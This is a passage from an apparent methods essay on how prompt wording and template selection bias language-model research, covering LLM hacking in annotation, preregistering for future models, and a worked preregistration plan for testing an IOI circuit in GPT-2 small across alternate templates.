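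The sharpest reply, *There is no generalizability crisis* (2022), rejects the idea that there is a population to sample from. It argues that no one can define the set of all possible ways to measure a psychological concept, and that the concept is more than the sum of its measurements. The lack of a defined population is a serious difficulty for templates too. Sclar and colleagues could sample formats at random because a small grammar generated them, but no one has a list of every reasonable sentence in which John gives Mary a bottle. A researcher who writes ten templates in an afternoon may produce ten very similar ones, and the estimate of σ_T will then be too small.

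The objection casts more doubt on the exact numbers than on the warning. If the population of wordings has no clear boundary, the 4.0-point standard error is only as reliable as the set of templates used to estimate it, but the 0.5-point standard error still applies only to one template. Researchers who reject random sampling can test a general claim on a wording where it seems likely to fail, which also requires a second template. Braver and Braver (2022) take a milder view and recommend incremental steps and meta-analysis, the pooling of results from separate studies. If several teams study the same circuit with their own templates, the differences between their results give some idea of how much the wording matters, though the teams will also differ in other ways.

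Messing treats prompts and items as random but models as fixed, because researchers usually choose a model deliberately and want to know about that one. His method requires all the wordings to measure the same thing, with the same task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring. This requirement gives a researcher grounds for excluding a template before seeing how it performs, though it doesn't fully define a population of wordings.

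### Choosing the template after the results

Suppose a component has no effect with any template, and a researcher tests it at the 5% level on k templates, each with its own items. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all of them find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times, so

chance of at least one false positive = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^k.

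If there is no real effect and each template is tested independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% for five templates and 40% for ten. When a researcher tries ten templates and reports only one that gave a significant result, readers can't tell that the error rate was 40% rather than 5%.

Results from different templates are rarely independent, particularly when the researcher reuses the same items, and correlation lowers the chance of at least one false positive. If all ten templates always give the same result, that chance is 5%, the same as for one template. For ten tests with normally distributed results, it is about 29% if every pair correlates at 0.5 and about 13% if every pair correlates at 0.9. Using ten near copies of a sentence therefore makes a false positive less likely, but it is also a weaker check on whether a true result holds across wordings.

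Selection distorts the size of a result as well as its significance. With two templates, the better score equals their average plus half the gap between them. The gap has a standard deviation of √2 × σ_T, and for a normal distribution the average size of such a gap, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times that. Half of it is σ_T/√π, or 0.56 standard deviations. For more templates the average comes from numerical integration:

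| Templates tried | Chance of a false positive if independent | Average bias of the best template, in standard deviations | Bias in points if σ_T is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.16 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.54 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.87 | 7.5 |

A model with an overall mean of 50% will therefore score about 56% on the best of ten templates. Reporting several templates doesn't remove the bias if the researcher chose them for their results. Scores on the best three of ten are on average 4.3 points too high, and because they roughly agree, they look like a successful robustness check.

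Testing the chosen template again on new items would reveal little of this overestimate. With 1,000 items per template, item error raises the standard deviation of the measured averages to 4.3 points, and the best of ten comes out about 6.6 points too high. New items would remove only the part due to lucky items, leaving about 5.7 points, because the model does perform better with that template. The result will therefore replicate for anyone who copies the wording. Showing that the score is unrepresentative requires testing other wordings, chosen without regard to their results.

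Messing applied the same calculation to leaderboards, where a company can submit many versions of a model, rather than try many templates, and publish the best score. His example used 27 versions, the number of private Llama-4 variants that earlier research had counted on Chatbot Arena. With one judge model and one prompt, chance alone gave the best of the 27 an expected gain of 56 points on the site's Elo scale. Averaging over five prompts and three judges reduced the expected gain to 32 points.

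### What fixing the template in advance changes

If a researcher fixes one template before seeing any results, there is only one test, and the false-positive rate for a claim about that template returns to 5%. The upward bias also disappears, since researchers who don't know the results will pick templates that are too favourable about as often as ones that are too harsh. But the estimate from each one-template study is still typically 4 points away from the overall mean, because the variance doesn't depend on when the researcher chose the template.

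Vaccaro concedes that any single preregistered specification is arbitrary, and suggests that researchers preregister a set of prompts, models and settings along with a rule for combining the results. Using several templates reduces σ_T²/T, and fixing the set in advance prevents researchers from dropping templates that give unwelcome results.

The protection also depends on how the researcher chose the template. A researcher who tries fifteen prompts in a pilot study and registers one may have picked it because it gave the expected pattern, so Vaccaro wants registrations to state how many prompts the researcher tried. In the example with ten templates and 1,000 items each, if the researcher registered the best template and ran it again on new items, the result would be properly preregistered but still about 5.7 points too high as an estimate for the task.

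Fixing the template before removing an attention head stops the researcher from searching for the sentence in which that head matters most. How much the head matters in other sentences remains unknown until someone tests them. Even if ten templates give similar results, an untested wording could give a different one.

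## Experiments on selection: how easily a chosen prompt gives a false result

The 40% chance of a false positive from ten templates is based on the assumption that the tests are independent and that each gives a false positive 5% of the time. Real prompts may break both assumptions. Similar prompts tend to give similar answers, which lowers the chance of finding a false result, but a model can also repeat the same mistake across prompts and raise that chance. Several researchers have therefore run many specifications and counted how often they could reach a false or contradictory conclusion.

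### 2,430 tests for one bias

Vaccaro simulated a study of anchoring, the tendency of a number that someone has just seen to pull their next estimate towards it. She combined six choices that a researcher might reasonably make:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | Nine, from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families |
| System prompt | A human-like persona, an incentive, or none |
| Distance of the anchor | High, medium or low |
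| Delivery of the anchor | In a comparison, embedded in the text, or incidental |
| Question to estimate | Five |
| Outliers | Include or exclude |

Multiplying the options gives 2,430 specifications. For each one she computed an anchoring index, following the psychologists Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman. Their original index, from 1995, is

anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

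If anchors of 1,000 and 200 lead to median estimates of 600 and 280, the index is 320/800, or 0.4. Zero means the anchor has no influence, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. Vaccaro's results ranged from negative values, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to values above 1. A researcher could have picked specifications that showed human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reversed anchoring.

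This range is weak evidence about the effect of wording alone. The nine models may differ in how strongly they anchor, the five questions are items rather than templates, and the highest and lowest of 2,430 results will always be far apart. Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models anchor.

Her more useful point is that a researcher can also select a robustness check. A paper might report consistent anchoring in three models from different families without mentioning that the researcher tested nine. Suppose that each model has a one-in-three chance of showing the effect, independently of the others. Three models named in advance would all show it in 4% of studies. A researcher who ran all nine could find three that showed it in 62% of studies, even without trying any of the other 269 combinations of settings. The same arithmetic applies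 to three templates out of nine.

### Wrong conclusions from text annotation

No one knows the right amount of anchoring for a language model, so we can't tell from the simulation which specifications gave a wrong answer. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) instead used tasks with human labels as a reference. Social scientists increasingly ask language models to sort texts into categories and then run statistical tests on the labels. Baumann and colleagues call it "LLM hacking" when the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, whether or not the researcher intended it.

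They ran 18 models on 37 labelling tasks from published social science, with five to seven prompts per task. The prompts came from earlier work where possible, and about a third were new paraphrases. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more economically right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They ran the same regression twice for each hypothesis, once with the human labels and once with the model's, and counted an error when the two led to different conclusions at the 5% level.

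| Error | Human labels | Model's labels | Average rate for GPT-4o | Hypotheses where at least one model and prompt produced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | No significant difference | Significant difference | 26.3% | 94.4% |
| Missed effect | Significant difference | No significant difference | 31.7% | 98.1% |
| Reversed effect | Significant difference | Significant difference the other way | 4.3% | 68.3% |

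The overall risk is the average of the error rate when the human labels show no difference and the error rate when they show one. It was 31% for GPT-4o, the best model, and 50% for the smallest models, which have a billion parameters.

The 94.4% figure is less surprising given the number of attempts. Eighteen models with at least five prompts each give 90 or more attempts per hypothesis, and 90 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. The figure also depends on being free to choose the model, so it doesn't support the abstract's claim that "just a handful of prompt paraphrases" is enough. With only the seven best models, it was 69.7%.

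The 26.3% is more worrying because it involves no search. Labels assigned at random gave a false positive only about 8% of the time. GPT-4o's labels were far more accurate than random ones, but its mistakes must often have differed between the groups being compared. For example, if a model labels any mention of taxes as right-wing, its labels will show a false difference between two parties when one discusses taxes more than the other. Accuracy gave only partial protection. On one task, labels that scored 93% on F1, a common measure of labelling accuracy, still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

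Some of these false positives may be small but real differences that the regression on human labels missed and the model's labels detected. The false-positive rate rose towards 70% where the human result was close to the significance threshold, as we would expect if this were happening. But the rate was also high for hypotheses far from the threshold, so borderline cases can't explain all the false positives.

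Hacking was harder when a conclusion had to hold across several combinations of model and prompt. Baumann and colleagues also recommend registering every model and prompt in advance and reporting the results from all of them, which would stop a researcher from picking favourable results. Neither step can rule out a mistake that all the prompts share. If a model confuses taxes with right-wing politics, for example, a paraphrase won't necessarily correct it.

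### The case against using language models at all

Kosch and Feger (2025) draw a broader conclusion in *Prompt-Hacking*, an opinion paper with no experiments. They compare adjusting a prompt until it gives the desired output with p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one is statistically significant. They coin the term PARKing, short for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes".

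They consider prompt-hacking the worse of the two. They argue that statistical methods are neutral tools that people misuse, and that others can expose the misuse by repeating the analysis. A language model has biases from its training and may answer differently each time, so even careful use can't guarantee a valid result. They advise against using a model for most data analysis ("just don't do it") and say that researchers who do use one should preregister their prompts.

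The 26.3% false-positive rate gives this advice some support. However, the alternative to a model is usually a person with a codebook, and people also have biases and respond to how their instructions are written. A fair comparison would look at both error rates, which depend on the task. The model's error rate can also depend on how fully the prompt explains the categories, as Çelebi and Penczynski found. Repeatability is mainly a worry with commercial models that a company can change or withdraw, since anyone can download GPT-2 small and run the same prompt again.

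The advice also doesn't apply when the model is the subject of the study. A researcher who wants to know how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John has to use GPT-2 small.

### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

A preregistered clinical trial is hard to cheat because the patients' results don't exist when the researcher writes the plan. With a language model, however, a researcher can try fifty prompts in an afternoon, register the best one and "confirm" it the next morning on a model that will give much the same answers. Even with a genuine date, the registration is then almost no evidence that the researcher chose the prompt before seeing its results.

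Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, it is hard to see what preregistration would add. Vaccaro replies that low cost is a reason for more restraint, and points out that medical researchers register meta-analyses even though the studies they will pool are already published. In her form, she asks researchers to disclose their pilot runs and relies on them to do so honestly.

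Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a remedy that depends less on trust. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and then runs the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released afterwards. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, so it might name model families, a maximum price and a minimum benchmark score. During the period they studied, a researcher who registered on a random day would have waited a median of about ten days for an eligible model.

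They evaluated the idea on two tasks in which they knew there was nothing to find:

- **Peer reviews.** The model labels 100 reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. Public chatbots did not yet exist, so the true share of AI reviews should be 0%. A result of 3% or more counts as a successful hack.
- **Food diaries.** The model compares 100 pairs of consecutive days from people's food logs and picks the day with fewer calories. No one had tried to change these people's diets, and the second day is lower about 50% of the time. A result of 53% or more counts as a hack, as if a researcher had claimed that a diet programme worked.

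The researchers ran each task in 11 configurations, each a combination of prompt and sampling settings. Four of the 11 changed only the sampling settings. Some prompts were neutral, while others leaned towards the desired answer, for instance by describing the second day as a follow-up on which people might choose healthier food. The researchers tested 20 general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, 14 of them released before they registered their own study on 25 March 2026.

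For every hack, Thomas and colleagues checked whether the same configuration also crossed the threshold on the next model to be released, skipping models that gave no valid output. Their main measure is

mitigation rate = hacks that fail on the next model / all hacks that have a next model.

The rate was 17 out of 23 for the reviews (73.9%, 95% confidence interval 54% to 87%) and 32 out of 44 for the diaries (72.7%, 95% confidence interval 58% to 84%). It stayed at 60% or above for a hypothetical cunning researcher who registers either the configuration with the highest rate on the current model or the one that has worked most often on all the models so far.

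The preregistered test used Grok 4.20, the first eligible model to appear after the registration. Seven configurations had hacked the model before it, GPT 5.4, and six of the seven failed on Grok 4.20. GPT 5.4 was not on the registered list of earlier models because it had come out only shortly before. Using it did not inflate the failure rate, since starting from GPT 5.3 instead would have given five hacks, all of which failed.

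Thomas and colleagues also respond to the suggestion that researchers could wait for a newer model and use it without registering anything. Four of the six later models still had at least one configuration that produced a hack, so a researcher free to search would have found it. A harder problem is that a researcher could quietly register several studies and publish the one that works. At the carry-over rate in the diaries, three independent registrations would give about a 62% chance of at least one success. Thomas and colleagues rely on the registries to prevent this by blocking near-duplicates and eventually making every registration public.

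### How many of the hacks were chance

A threshold of 53% is easy to cross by luck. If a model's 100 answers were fair coin tosses, the second day would get at least 53 of them in 31% of runs. The next model would then fail to repeat the result 69% of the time, so the mitigation rate would be 69% even if the prompts had no effect, compared with the measured rate of 72.7%.

The results themselves provide a better comparison than coin tosses. A configuration that scored above 53% on one model did so again on the next in 12 of 44 cases (27%), compared with 31 of 129 cases (24%) for a configuration that had not. Knowing that a prompt had "worked" on one model therefore barely helped predict whether it would work on another.

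Two of the configurations show how small a change can decide whether a configuration passes. Both use the same neutral prompt at temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most probable token. They differ only in a setting that discards improbable tokens, which should hardly matter at that temperature, so running both is almost the same as running one twice. At least one of the two passed on eight models, but both passed on only four. Many hacks on this task would probably have disappeared if the researcher had run the same prompt again.

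Thomas and colleagues varied the threshold and found that the mitigation rate stays high unless the threshold is very low. A recount of their published results for the diaries shows that coin tosses would produce much the same pattern:

| Threshold | Hacks with a next model | Share that failed on the next model | Share expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 86 | 41% | 54% |
| 53% | 44 | 73% | 69% |
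| 55% | 19 | 84% | 82% |
| 57% | 7 | 100% | 90% |
| 59% | 2 | 100% | 96% |

Only the 59% threshold corresponds to an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level. Two of the 184 results reached it, fewer than expected by chance, and both came from a model that failed to return valid answers for some of the pairs. By this standard, these 11 configurations produced hardly any p-hacking for the protocol to prevent.

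The prompt with worked examples may be an exception. It exceeded 53% on 8 of the 17 models that gave valid answers to it, and five of those eight hacks carried over. This could reflect a real slant in the wording. However, five of seven hacks also carried over for the neutral prompt with improbable tokens discarded, which has no slant. The worked-examples prompt was also picked out from 11 configurations after the results were seen, so it needs a fresh test.

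Thomas and colleagues ran a power analysis to check that the protocol doesn't also suppress true effects. They resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs, then compared how often the next model detected the effect again with how often the same model did so on resampled pairs. The two rates were similar at every effect strength, and their confidence intervals overlapped. Waiting for a new model therefore reduced power only slightly. But the similar rates also suggest that changing the model adds little beyond what changing the sample does. If so, testing the old model on fresh diaries might have stopped many of the same hacks.

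Their power figures also depend on the lenient threshold. If a model labelled every pair correctly and the true share was 55%, a sample of 100 pairs would reach 53% about 69% of the time but reach 59% only about 24% of the time. A researcher who wants the usual protection against false positives would need many more than 100 pairs to detect an effect that small.

The peer reviews are better evidence, because luck in drawing the sample can't turn a human review into an AI one. Every hack on this task reflects actual mislabelling, although ten of the 23 were at exactly 3%, one review over the threshold. Here a hack on one model did predict a hack on the next, with a rate of 26% (6 in 23) after a hack and 10% (16 in 163) otherwise. So the protocol stopped most hacks on this task, but a prompt that had already produced one was still more likely to produce another.

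Much of the protection came from switching between companies. One slanted prompt, which described AI detection as promising and gave rules for unclear cases, crossed 3% on all five OpenAI models from GPT 5 to GPT 5.4 and failed only on GPT 5.5. A researcher who registered that prompt for "the next OpenAI model" would have succeeded four times out of five. Thomas and colleagues found a mitigation rate of at least 50% within each company, but they warn that these figures rest on few cases and advise researchers to make several companies' models eligible.

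The preregistered result of six out of seven is weaker than it sounds for similar reasons. Six of the seven hacks were on the diaries, and all six used the neutral task wording. They varied in sampling settings and in whether each prompt contained one pair or ten. Every slanted prompt scored 51% on GPT 5.4. With a pass rate of about 24%, one or two of the six would be expected to carry over by chance, and one did.

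The protocol still has some use. P-hacking often consists of finding a lucky result and reporting it, and a new model is one way to get answers the researcher has not already seen. There is much less evidence that a deliberately slanted wording stops working on the next model, and it comes mainly from 23 cases in one task.

### Why a new model can't test a claim about an old one

The protocol suits claims that should hold for any capable model. If a diet programme works, another model should be able to detect the effect in the food diaries, and if it can't, that counts against the claim.

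A claim about a circuit is usually about one set of weights. The IOI circuit consists of particular heads in GPT-2 small. Another model may have a different number of layers and heads, so there is no "same head" to switch off. The original finding could still be true of GPT-2 small even if another model completes the sentence about Mary and John by a different route. A similar route would be interesting evidence about models in general, but it wouldn't show that the researcher's template was representative for GPT-2 small. Activation patching would also be impractical on the models in the evaluation, because it requires access to the activations, and Thomas and colleagues reached these commercial models through an online service that returns text.

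The objection about access is strongest here, because GPT-2 small has been freely available since 2019 and anyone can patch every head with every template before registering a plan. A researcher can still test the model on new wordings, if someone writes them without running them first and the researcher commits to reporting the results from all of them.

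## How to fix alternate wordings before the run

Suppose a researcher has patched GPT-2 small with the sentence about Mary, John and the bottle and found six attention heads that seem to produce the answer. To test these heads fairly on other wordings, the researcher needs a plan that prevents choosing among the wordings after seeing the results. Vaccaro's registration form covers most of what the plan needs, but she designed it for experiments on behaviour, so a study of a model's internals needs extra rules about the sentences themselves.

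Some researchers doubt that cheap experiments need a plan. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) used language models as stand-ins for people in economic experiments. Vaccaro disputes their objection about one-dollar experiments.

Their objection makes sense for that purpose. Horton and colleagues compare simulation with building an economic theory, and they expect researchers to confirm the results in experiments with people. A false lead then wastes one experiment. But no experiment with people can show whether six heads in GPT-2 small matter, so the study of the model has to include the confirmatory test.

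### Stating the claim and writing the alternates

The researcher first writes down the claim and the range of wordings it covers. For the six heads, the claim might be that removing them lowers the logit difference more than removing random heads does. The range might be English sentences where two named people share a setting and one gives the other an object. This includes sentences with new verbs or either order of the names, but excludes translations and sentences that mention a third person.

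Horton and colleagues' variations show why the range has to be explicit. They asked models whether a shop acts fairly when it raises the price of snow shovels after a storm. They then translated the question into ten languages, had GPT-4 write ten versions with a different product, place or event, and had it write ten more that should make people answer differently. One version keeps almost the same sentences but has a bakery raise the price of bread before a holiday, so it tests a new item more than a new wording. The versions meant to change people's answers can't test robustness in the usual sense, because a different response may be the right one. The paper describes the effects as robust to dozens of permutations, but translations, new products and new scenarios each support a different claim.

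Any five sentences are an arbitrary choice from thousands. Vaccaro replies to this objection that a registered set at least lets readers see which of the possible wordings the researcher tested. It can't prove the claim for other wordings, but if the researcher also states how they wrote the sentences, someone else can write five more in the same way and see whether the result holds.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, describe such a method in detail. They needed paraphrases for twelve tasks that researchers use to study circuits, including IOI. The language model Claude drafted the templates from the original prompts and a list of constraints, the researchers edited or rejected drafts that read badly or changed the meaning, and a script filled the slots. They did not let a language model paraphrase each finished prompt, because even strong models swap in pronouns,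 drop words or reorder the sentence. For IOI they list the grammatical changes they used, and five of them give these alternates for the running example:

| Change | Draft template, filled with the example |
|---|---|
| Open with a subordinate clause | While Mary and John were at the store, John handed the bottle to |
| Turn the opening into a noun phrase | Following Mary and John's trip to the store, John gave the bottle to |
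| Split the sentence | Mary and John visited the store. John then handed the bottle to |
| Change the connective and the verb | Afterwards, Mary and John went to the store, and John passed the bottle to |
| Move the place to the front | At the store, Mary and John talked, and John offered the bottle to |

Making a different change for each sentence helps to avoid five near copies.

### Checking equivalence without running the model

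The next step is to have people, rather than the model, check that the drafts pose the same task. Several readers who have seen no results can complete each prompt and say whether any other answer would be acceptable. If one of them thinks John might be giving the bottle to a shop assistant, the researcher can rewrite or drop that sentence. Dropping it at this stage causes no selection bias, as long as nobody has run the model to see which sentences work.

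Activation patching needs stricter checks, because it compares a clean prompt with a corrupted one. Zhang and colleagues imposed five constraints on every paraphrase. The faulty sentences here are invented to show what each one prevents:

| Constraint | Faulty version | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The last token stays the same | "… John gave the bottle to his friend" | The next word no longer has to be a name |
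| The key names appear as often as in the original | "… John took John's bottle and gave it to" | A third "John" may affect heads that detect repeated names |
| The clean and corrupted prompts differ only in the swapped name | "gave" in one and "handed" in the other | The patch also carries the change of verb |
| No other word gives away the answer | "… John looked at her and gave the bottle to" | "Her" points to Mary |
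| No new person or source appears | "A journalist wrote that … John gave the bottle to" | The journalist is another possible recipient |

The researchers' scripts split each prompt at the slot for the name, compared the text before and after it byte by byte, and stopped with an error if a pair failed. But some of the frames seem to break the rule against new sources. The paraphrases for subject–verb agreement include a biographer's account and a witness statement, and those for capital cities include a journalist's column. Claude also wrote the checking scripts, so it could have made the same mistake in a template and in the script meant to catch it. These apparent breaches remained even though the researchers also inspected the templates by hand, which is a good reason to have someone outside the project read them too.

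The clean and corrupted versions of a sentence should also have the same number of tokens. Otherwise, as Zhang and colleagues explain, the difference between their activations reflects incidental differences in the text as well as the change of name. Alternate templates can differ from each other in length, but the researcher should then identify positions by their role, such as "the second mention of the giver", instead of by number.

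The split version, one of the five drafts, has a tokenization problem. GPT-2's tokenizer usually includes the space before a word in its token, so "Mary" at the start of a text is a different token from "Mary" in the middle of a sentence. The first word of the split version is therefore a different token from the right answer. Starting the sentence with "Yesterday," fixes this, and the researcher can find the problem without looking at any predictions.

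### Recording the exact strings and the pilot work

Vaccaro wants the registration to contain every prompt word for word, including any system message and worked examples. Summaries are not enough, since Sclar and colleagues found that even a missing colon can change a score. She also asks for the exact version of the model. For a downloadable model, that means the hash of the weights, a short string of characters computed from a file, which changes if any part of the file changes.

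A hash works equally well for prompts. The researcher saves the templates, names, places and objects in one file and puts its hash in the registration. Readers can later confirm that the file is unchanged, even if the researcher kept it private until the run.

The registration also needs a public time stamp from a registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF). WICSC (2025) explains in a guide to OSF that a submitted registration stays a draft until its authors approve it or 48 hours pass, so the researcher should wait for the final version before starting the run. General forms need some adaptation. The first question in the *Preregistration Template from AsPredicted.org* is whether researchers have already collected any data, and the template discourages the answer "yes". For GPT-2 small, the useful question is whether anyone on the team has run these sentences through the model.

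Researchers using Vaccaro's form attest that they have not begun collecting data. They must also describe their pilot work, including which models they used during development and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. She offers this disclosure in response to the objection that someone could try versions in private and register only the one that worked. She concedes that dishonest researchers can lie, but argues that a public record makes lying riskier, especially if they also have to share their raw outputs.

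Disclosure may not be enough for GPT-2 small, and registering for an unreleased model would not help because the claim is about particular heads in an existing one. The researcher could instead publish the list of heads first and then ask a colleague to write and register the confirmation sentences, so that the list can't have been tuned to them. This safeguard works only if the colleague doesn't run the sentences or let the researcher choose among them.

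Maziarz argues in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* that even with detailed plans, teams can register designs that are likely to contradict the literature, which he calls pre-hacking. This is possible because small design changes can alter a result, and journals reward results that differ from earlier ones. For example, one team might register wordings on which the six heads matter, and another might register wordings on which they don't. Their papers would conflict even though each team followed its plan. If the later team included the earlier team's templates in its wording set, readers could see whether the wording explained the disagreement.

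Others consider open code a sufficient safeguard, since anyone can rerun a computational experiment. Vaccaro replies that the code reproduces the reported analysis but not the ones the researcher abandoned, and that busy reviewers rarely test alternatives. Her point about reviewers is weaker for GPT-2 small than for a large commercial model, because a sceptic can test a sixth template with very little compute. But someone still has to run that test, and the code doesn't show how many templates the researcher tried first.

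### Keeping discovery and confirmation templates apart

A researcher uses discovery templates to find an effect and keeps confirmation templates aside to test it. Standard machine learning benchmarks have a similar division, with test data that developers are not supposed to use while building a model. Vaccaro points out that behavioural experiments often have nothing comparable, because researchers write the prompts specially for each study. In these experiments, the unused confirmation templates can serve as the test data.

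Any template that influenced the choice of heads counts as a discovery template, even if the heads had no effect on it. Suppose a researcher tried eleven wordings and dropped two heads because they had no effect on the eighth. The eighth wording can't confirm the remaining six heads, because it helped to select them. The confirmation run also needs new names and objects. Otherwise a result could depend on unusual items, such as "the keys", on which GPT-2 small nearly always failed in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's experiment.

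Vaccaro argues that researchers who register can still explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory. She is answering critics who worry that registration discourages exploration, which has produced many of the field's surprising findings. For the six heads, the researcher can patch every head on any number of discovery templates before registering. If an unregistered sixth wording later gives a striking result, the researcher can report it as exploratory and make it the hypothesis of the next study. Vaccaro acknowledges that registration takes time and can oblige researchers to report an analysis that they later consider poor.

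Some choices are left out of a plan because nobody notices them. Maziarz cites a study of a preregistered clinical trial in the Netherlands, in which the researchers made certain decisions without considering any alternative. Running the complete analysis on the discovery templates first should expose many of these choices. For example, the code will stop if nobody has decided how to handle a name that takes up two tokens.

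### Fixing the score and the treatment of failed templates

Researchers who fix only the wordings can still make many other choices to suit the results. In a simulation that Maziarz describes, Simmons and colleagues varied five common choices in psychology, such as which of two outcomes to report and whether to drop a condition. Together, these choices raised the false-positive rate from 5% to over 60%. Vaccaro's form therefore has fields for the main outcome, the statistical test, the decision rule and the treatment of refused or malformed answers. If a language model marks the answers, its prompt and version also go in the form. For a patching study, the researcher should add the corrupted prompts, the method of switching heads off and whether the metric is a raw logit difference or a ratio.

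The plan also has to cover templates on which the intact model can't do the task. On these, removing heads can barely lower performance, and ratios become unstable. Zhang and colleagues met this problem with two number-comparison tasks on Pythia-160M, a small open model. Their score divides by the gap between the model's normal result and its result with every head patched. The score should run from 1 to 0, but because the gap was small, it rose above 1.5 and fell below −0.5, even when they patched the heads in random order. They could therefore learn little from it about which heads mattered.

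A simple eligibility rule is to require the intact model to have a mean logit difference of at least 1 on a template. The rule doesn't depend on what the six heads do, so the researcher can't use it to remove templates on which the heads fail. The researcher should also specify in the registration whether an ineligible template counts as a failure, is dropped or is replaced by a reserve. Dropping it without a rule could turn "four of five" into "four of four". Vaccaro allows this kind of conditional step if researchers write it in advance, and gives the example of adding 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy falls below 20%.

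### Combining the results

Suppose that removing the six heads lowers the logit difference by 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 on four templates but raises it by 0.3 on the fifth. The mean drop is 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.8, so the result would pass a rule based on the average effect but fail one that required a drop on every template. Unless the researcher has registered one of these rules before the run, they can still choose between them after seeing the results.

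Vaccaro lists three ways to combine results. A specification curve plots every result in order of size, hierarchical pooling jointly estimates the average effect and its spread across templates, and a worst-case summary reports the least favourable result. She gives no error rates for them.

The mean suits a claim about the average wording, and it can detect an effect too small to establish with any single template. But it can hide a template on which the effect disappears or reverses, so the researcher should report the individual results beside it. The worst case reveals such a template, but it tends to get worse as the researcher tests more wordings, just as the best case tends to get better.

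Other rules count how many templates pass a test of their own. The table shows five templates, each tested at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect:

| Rule | False success if the tests are independent | Highest possible false success if they are dependent | Success if every effect is real and the tests are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one passes | 23% | 25% | Over 99.9% |
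| At least three pass | 0.12% | 8.3% | 94% |
| At least four pass | 0.003% | 6.25% | 74% |
| All five pass | 0.00003% | 5% | 33% |

A "false success" here means that the rule for success is met although the effect is absent from every template. If passing on any one of the five templates is enough, the researcher has five chances of a false success and needs to correct for multiple tests. Testing each template at the 1% level keeps the overall chance of a false success at or below 5%. Even then, a success shows only that the effect exists with at least one of the wordings.

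Requiring all five templates to pass needs no such correction. If the effect is absent from even one template, that template passes by chance at most 5% of the time, so all five pass at most 5% of the time too. But the rule reduces power. If the tests are independent and each has 80% power, five real effects all pass in 0.8⁵, or 33%, of studies. For all five to pass in 80% of studies, each test would need about 96% power. For an ordinary one-sided test of a mean, that takes roughly 1.8 times as many items per template, which requires little extra compute on GPT-2 small but could be a serious burden in a study with people.

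### An invented registration

An invented plan for the six heads shows how these decisions fit together:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Removing the six heads lowers the logit difference more than removing random heads does, within the stated range of sentences |
| Model | GPT-2 small, with the hash of its weights |
| Discovery | One template, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", and the layer and number of each head found with it |
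| Pilot work | No other wording tried and no confirmation sentence run |
| Confirmation templates | The five alternates, corrected and stored as exact strings, with two reserves and the hash of the file |
| Items | 500 new combinations of names, places and objects per template, half with the names in each order |
| Removal | Replace each head's output with its average, for that template, over sentences with three unrelated names |
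| Score | Drop in the mean logit difference |
| Eligibility | The intact model has a mean logit difference of at least 1. Reserves replace ineligible templates in a fixed order, and any place left empty counts as a failure |
| Test on each template | The drop exceeds the drop from at least 950 of 999 random sets of six heads |
| Combining rule | At least four of the five templates pass |
| Report | Every template, including ineligible ones |

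The random sets should come from the same layers as the six heads, because heads in some layers may affect the output more than heads elsewhere. If the six heads are no better than a random set, the chance of beating at least 950 of the 999 is 5%. With independent tests, the chance that at least four of the five templates pass is

5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00003,

which is 0.003%, or about one study in 33,000.

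The tests are probably far from independent. A random set that happens to include an important head is likely to do well on several templates, because they all ask the same model to complete a similar sentence. If the five results always agreed, 5% of studies would produce a false success. The worst case is 6.25%. There are on average 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 false passes per study, however the tests depend on each other, and if these always came in groups of exactly four, a group would appear in 0.25/4 = 6.25% of studies. The researcher should therefore not report the 0.003% figure, which assumes independence. Testing each template at the 4% level would keep the chance of a false success at or below 5% under any dependence.

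Success also doesn't show that the effect is real in four wordings. Suppose the heads matter on three templates, which always pass, but not on the other two. The rule succeeds if either of those two passes by chance, which happens 9.75% of the time if the tests are independent. A researcher who wants to claim four real effects should test each template at the 2.5% level, which keeps the chance of this error at or below 5%. For an ordinary one-sided test, that would lower the power on each template from 80% to about 70%, and the chance that at least four of five real effects pass from 74% to 53%.

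After the run, the researcher reports all five results, whether or not the rule succeeded. Published psychology studies often don't meet this standard. Maziarz cites one review in which about half of preregistered experiments failed to report every planned hypothesis, and another that found frequent undisclosed departures from the plan. Vaccaro accepts departures if researchers disclose and justify them. If the researcher finds a typo in the noun-phrase template after the run, they should report the result for the registered string, explain the error, and report the corrected sentence separately as exploratory.

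## Case reports: studies that fixed wordings or rules first

A paper may support its claim to have fixed its wordings or rules in advance with a public registration, file hashes, a list of saved versions or just the researchers' word. Each gives an outsider different evidence, and recent studies show how strong that evidence is.

### Two paraphrases of one request

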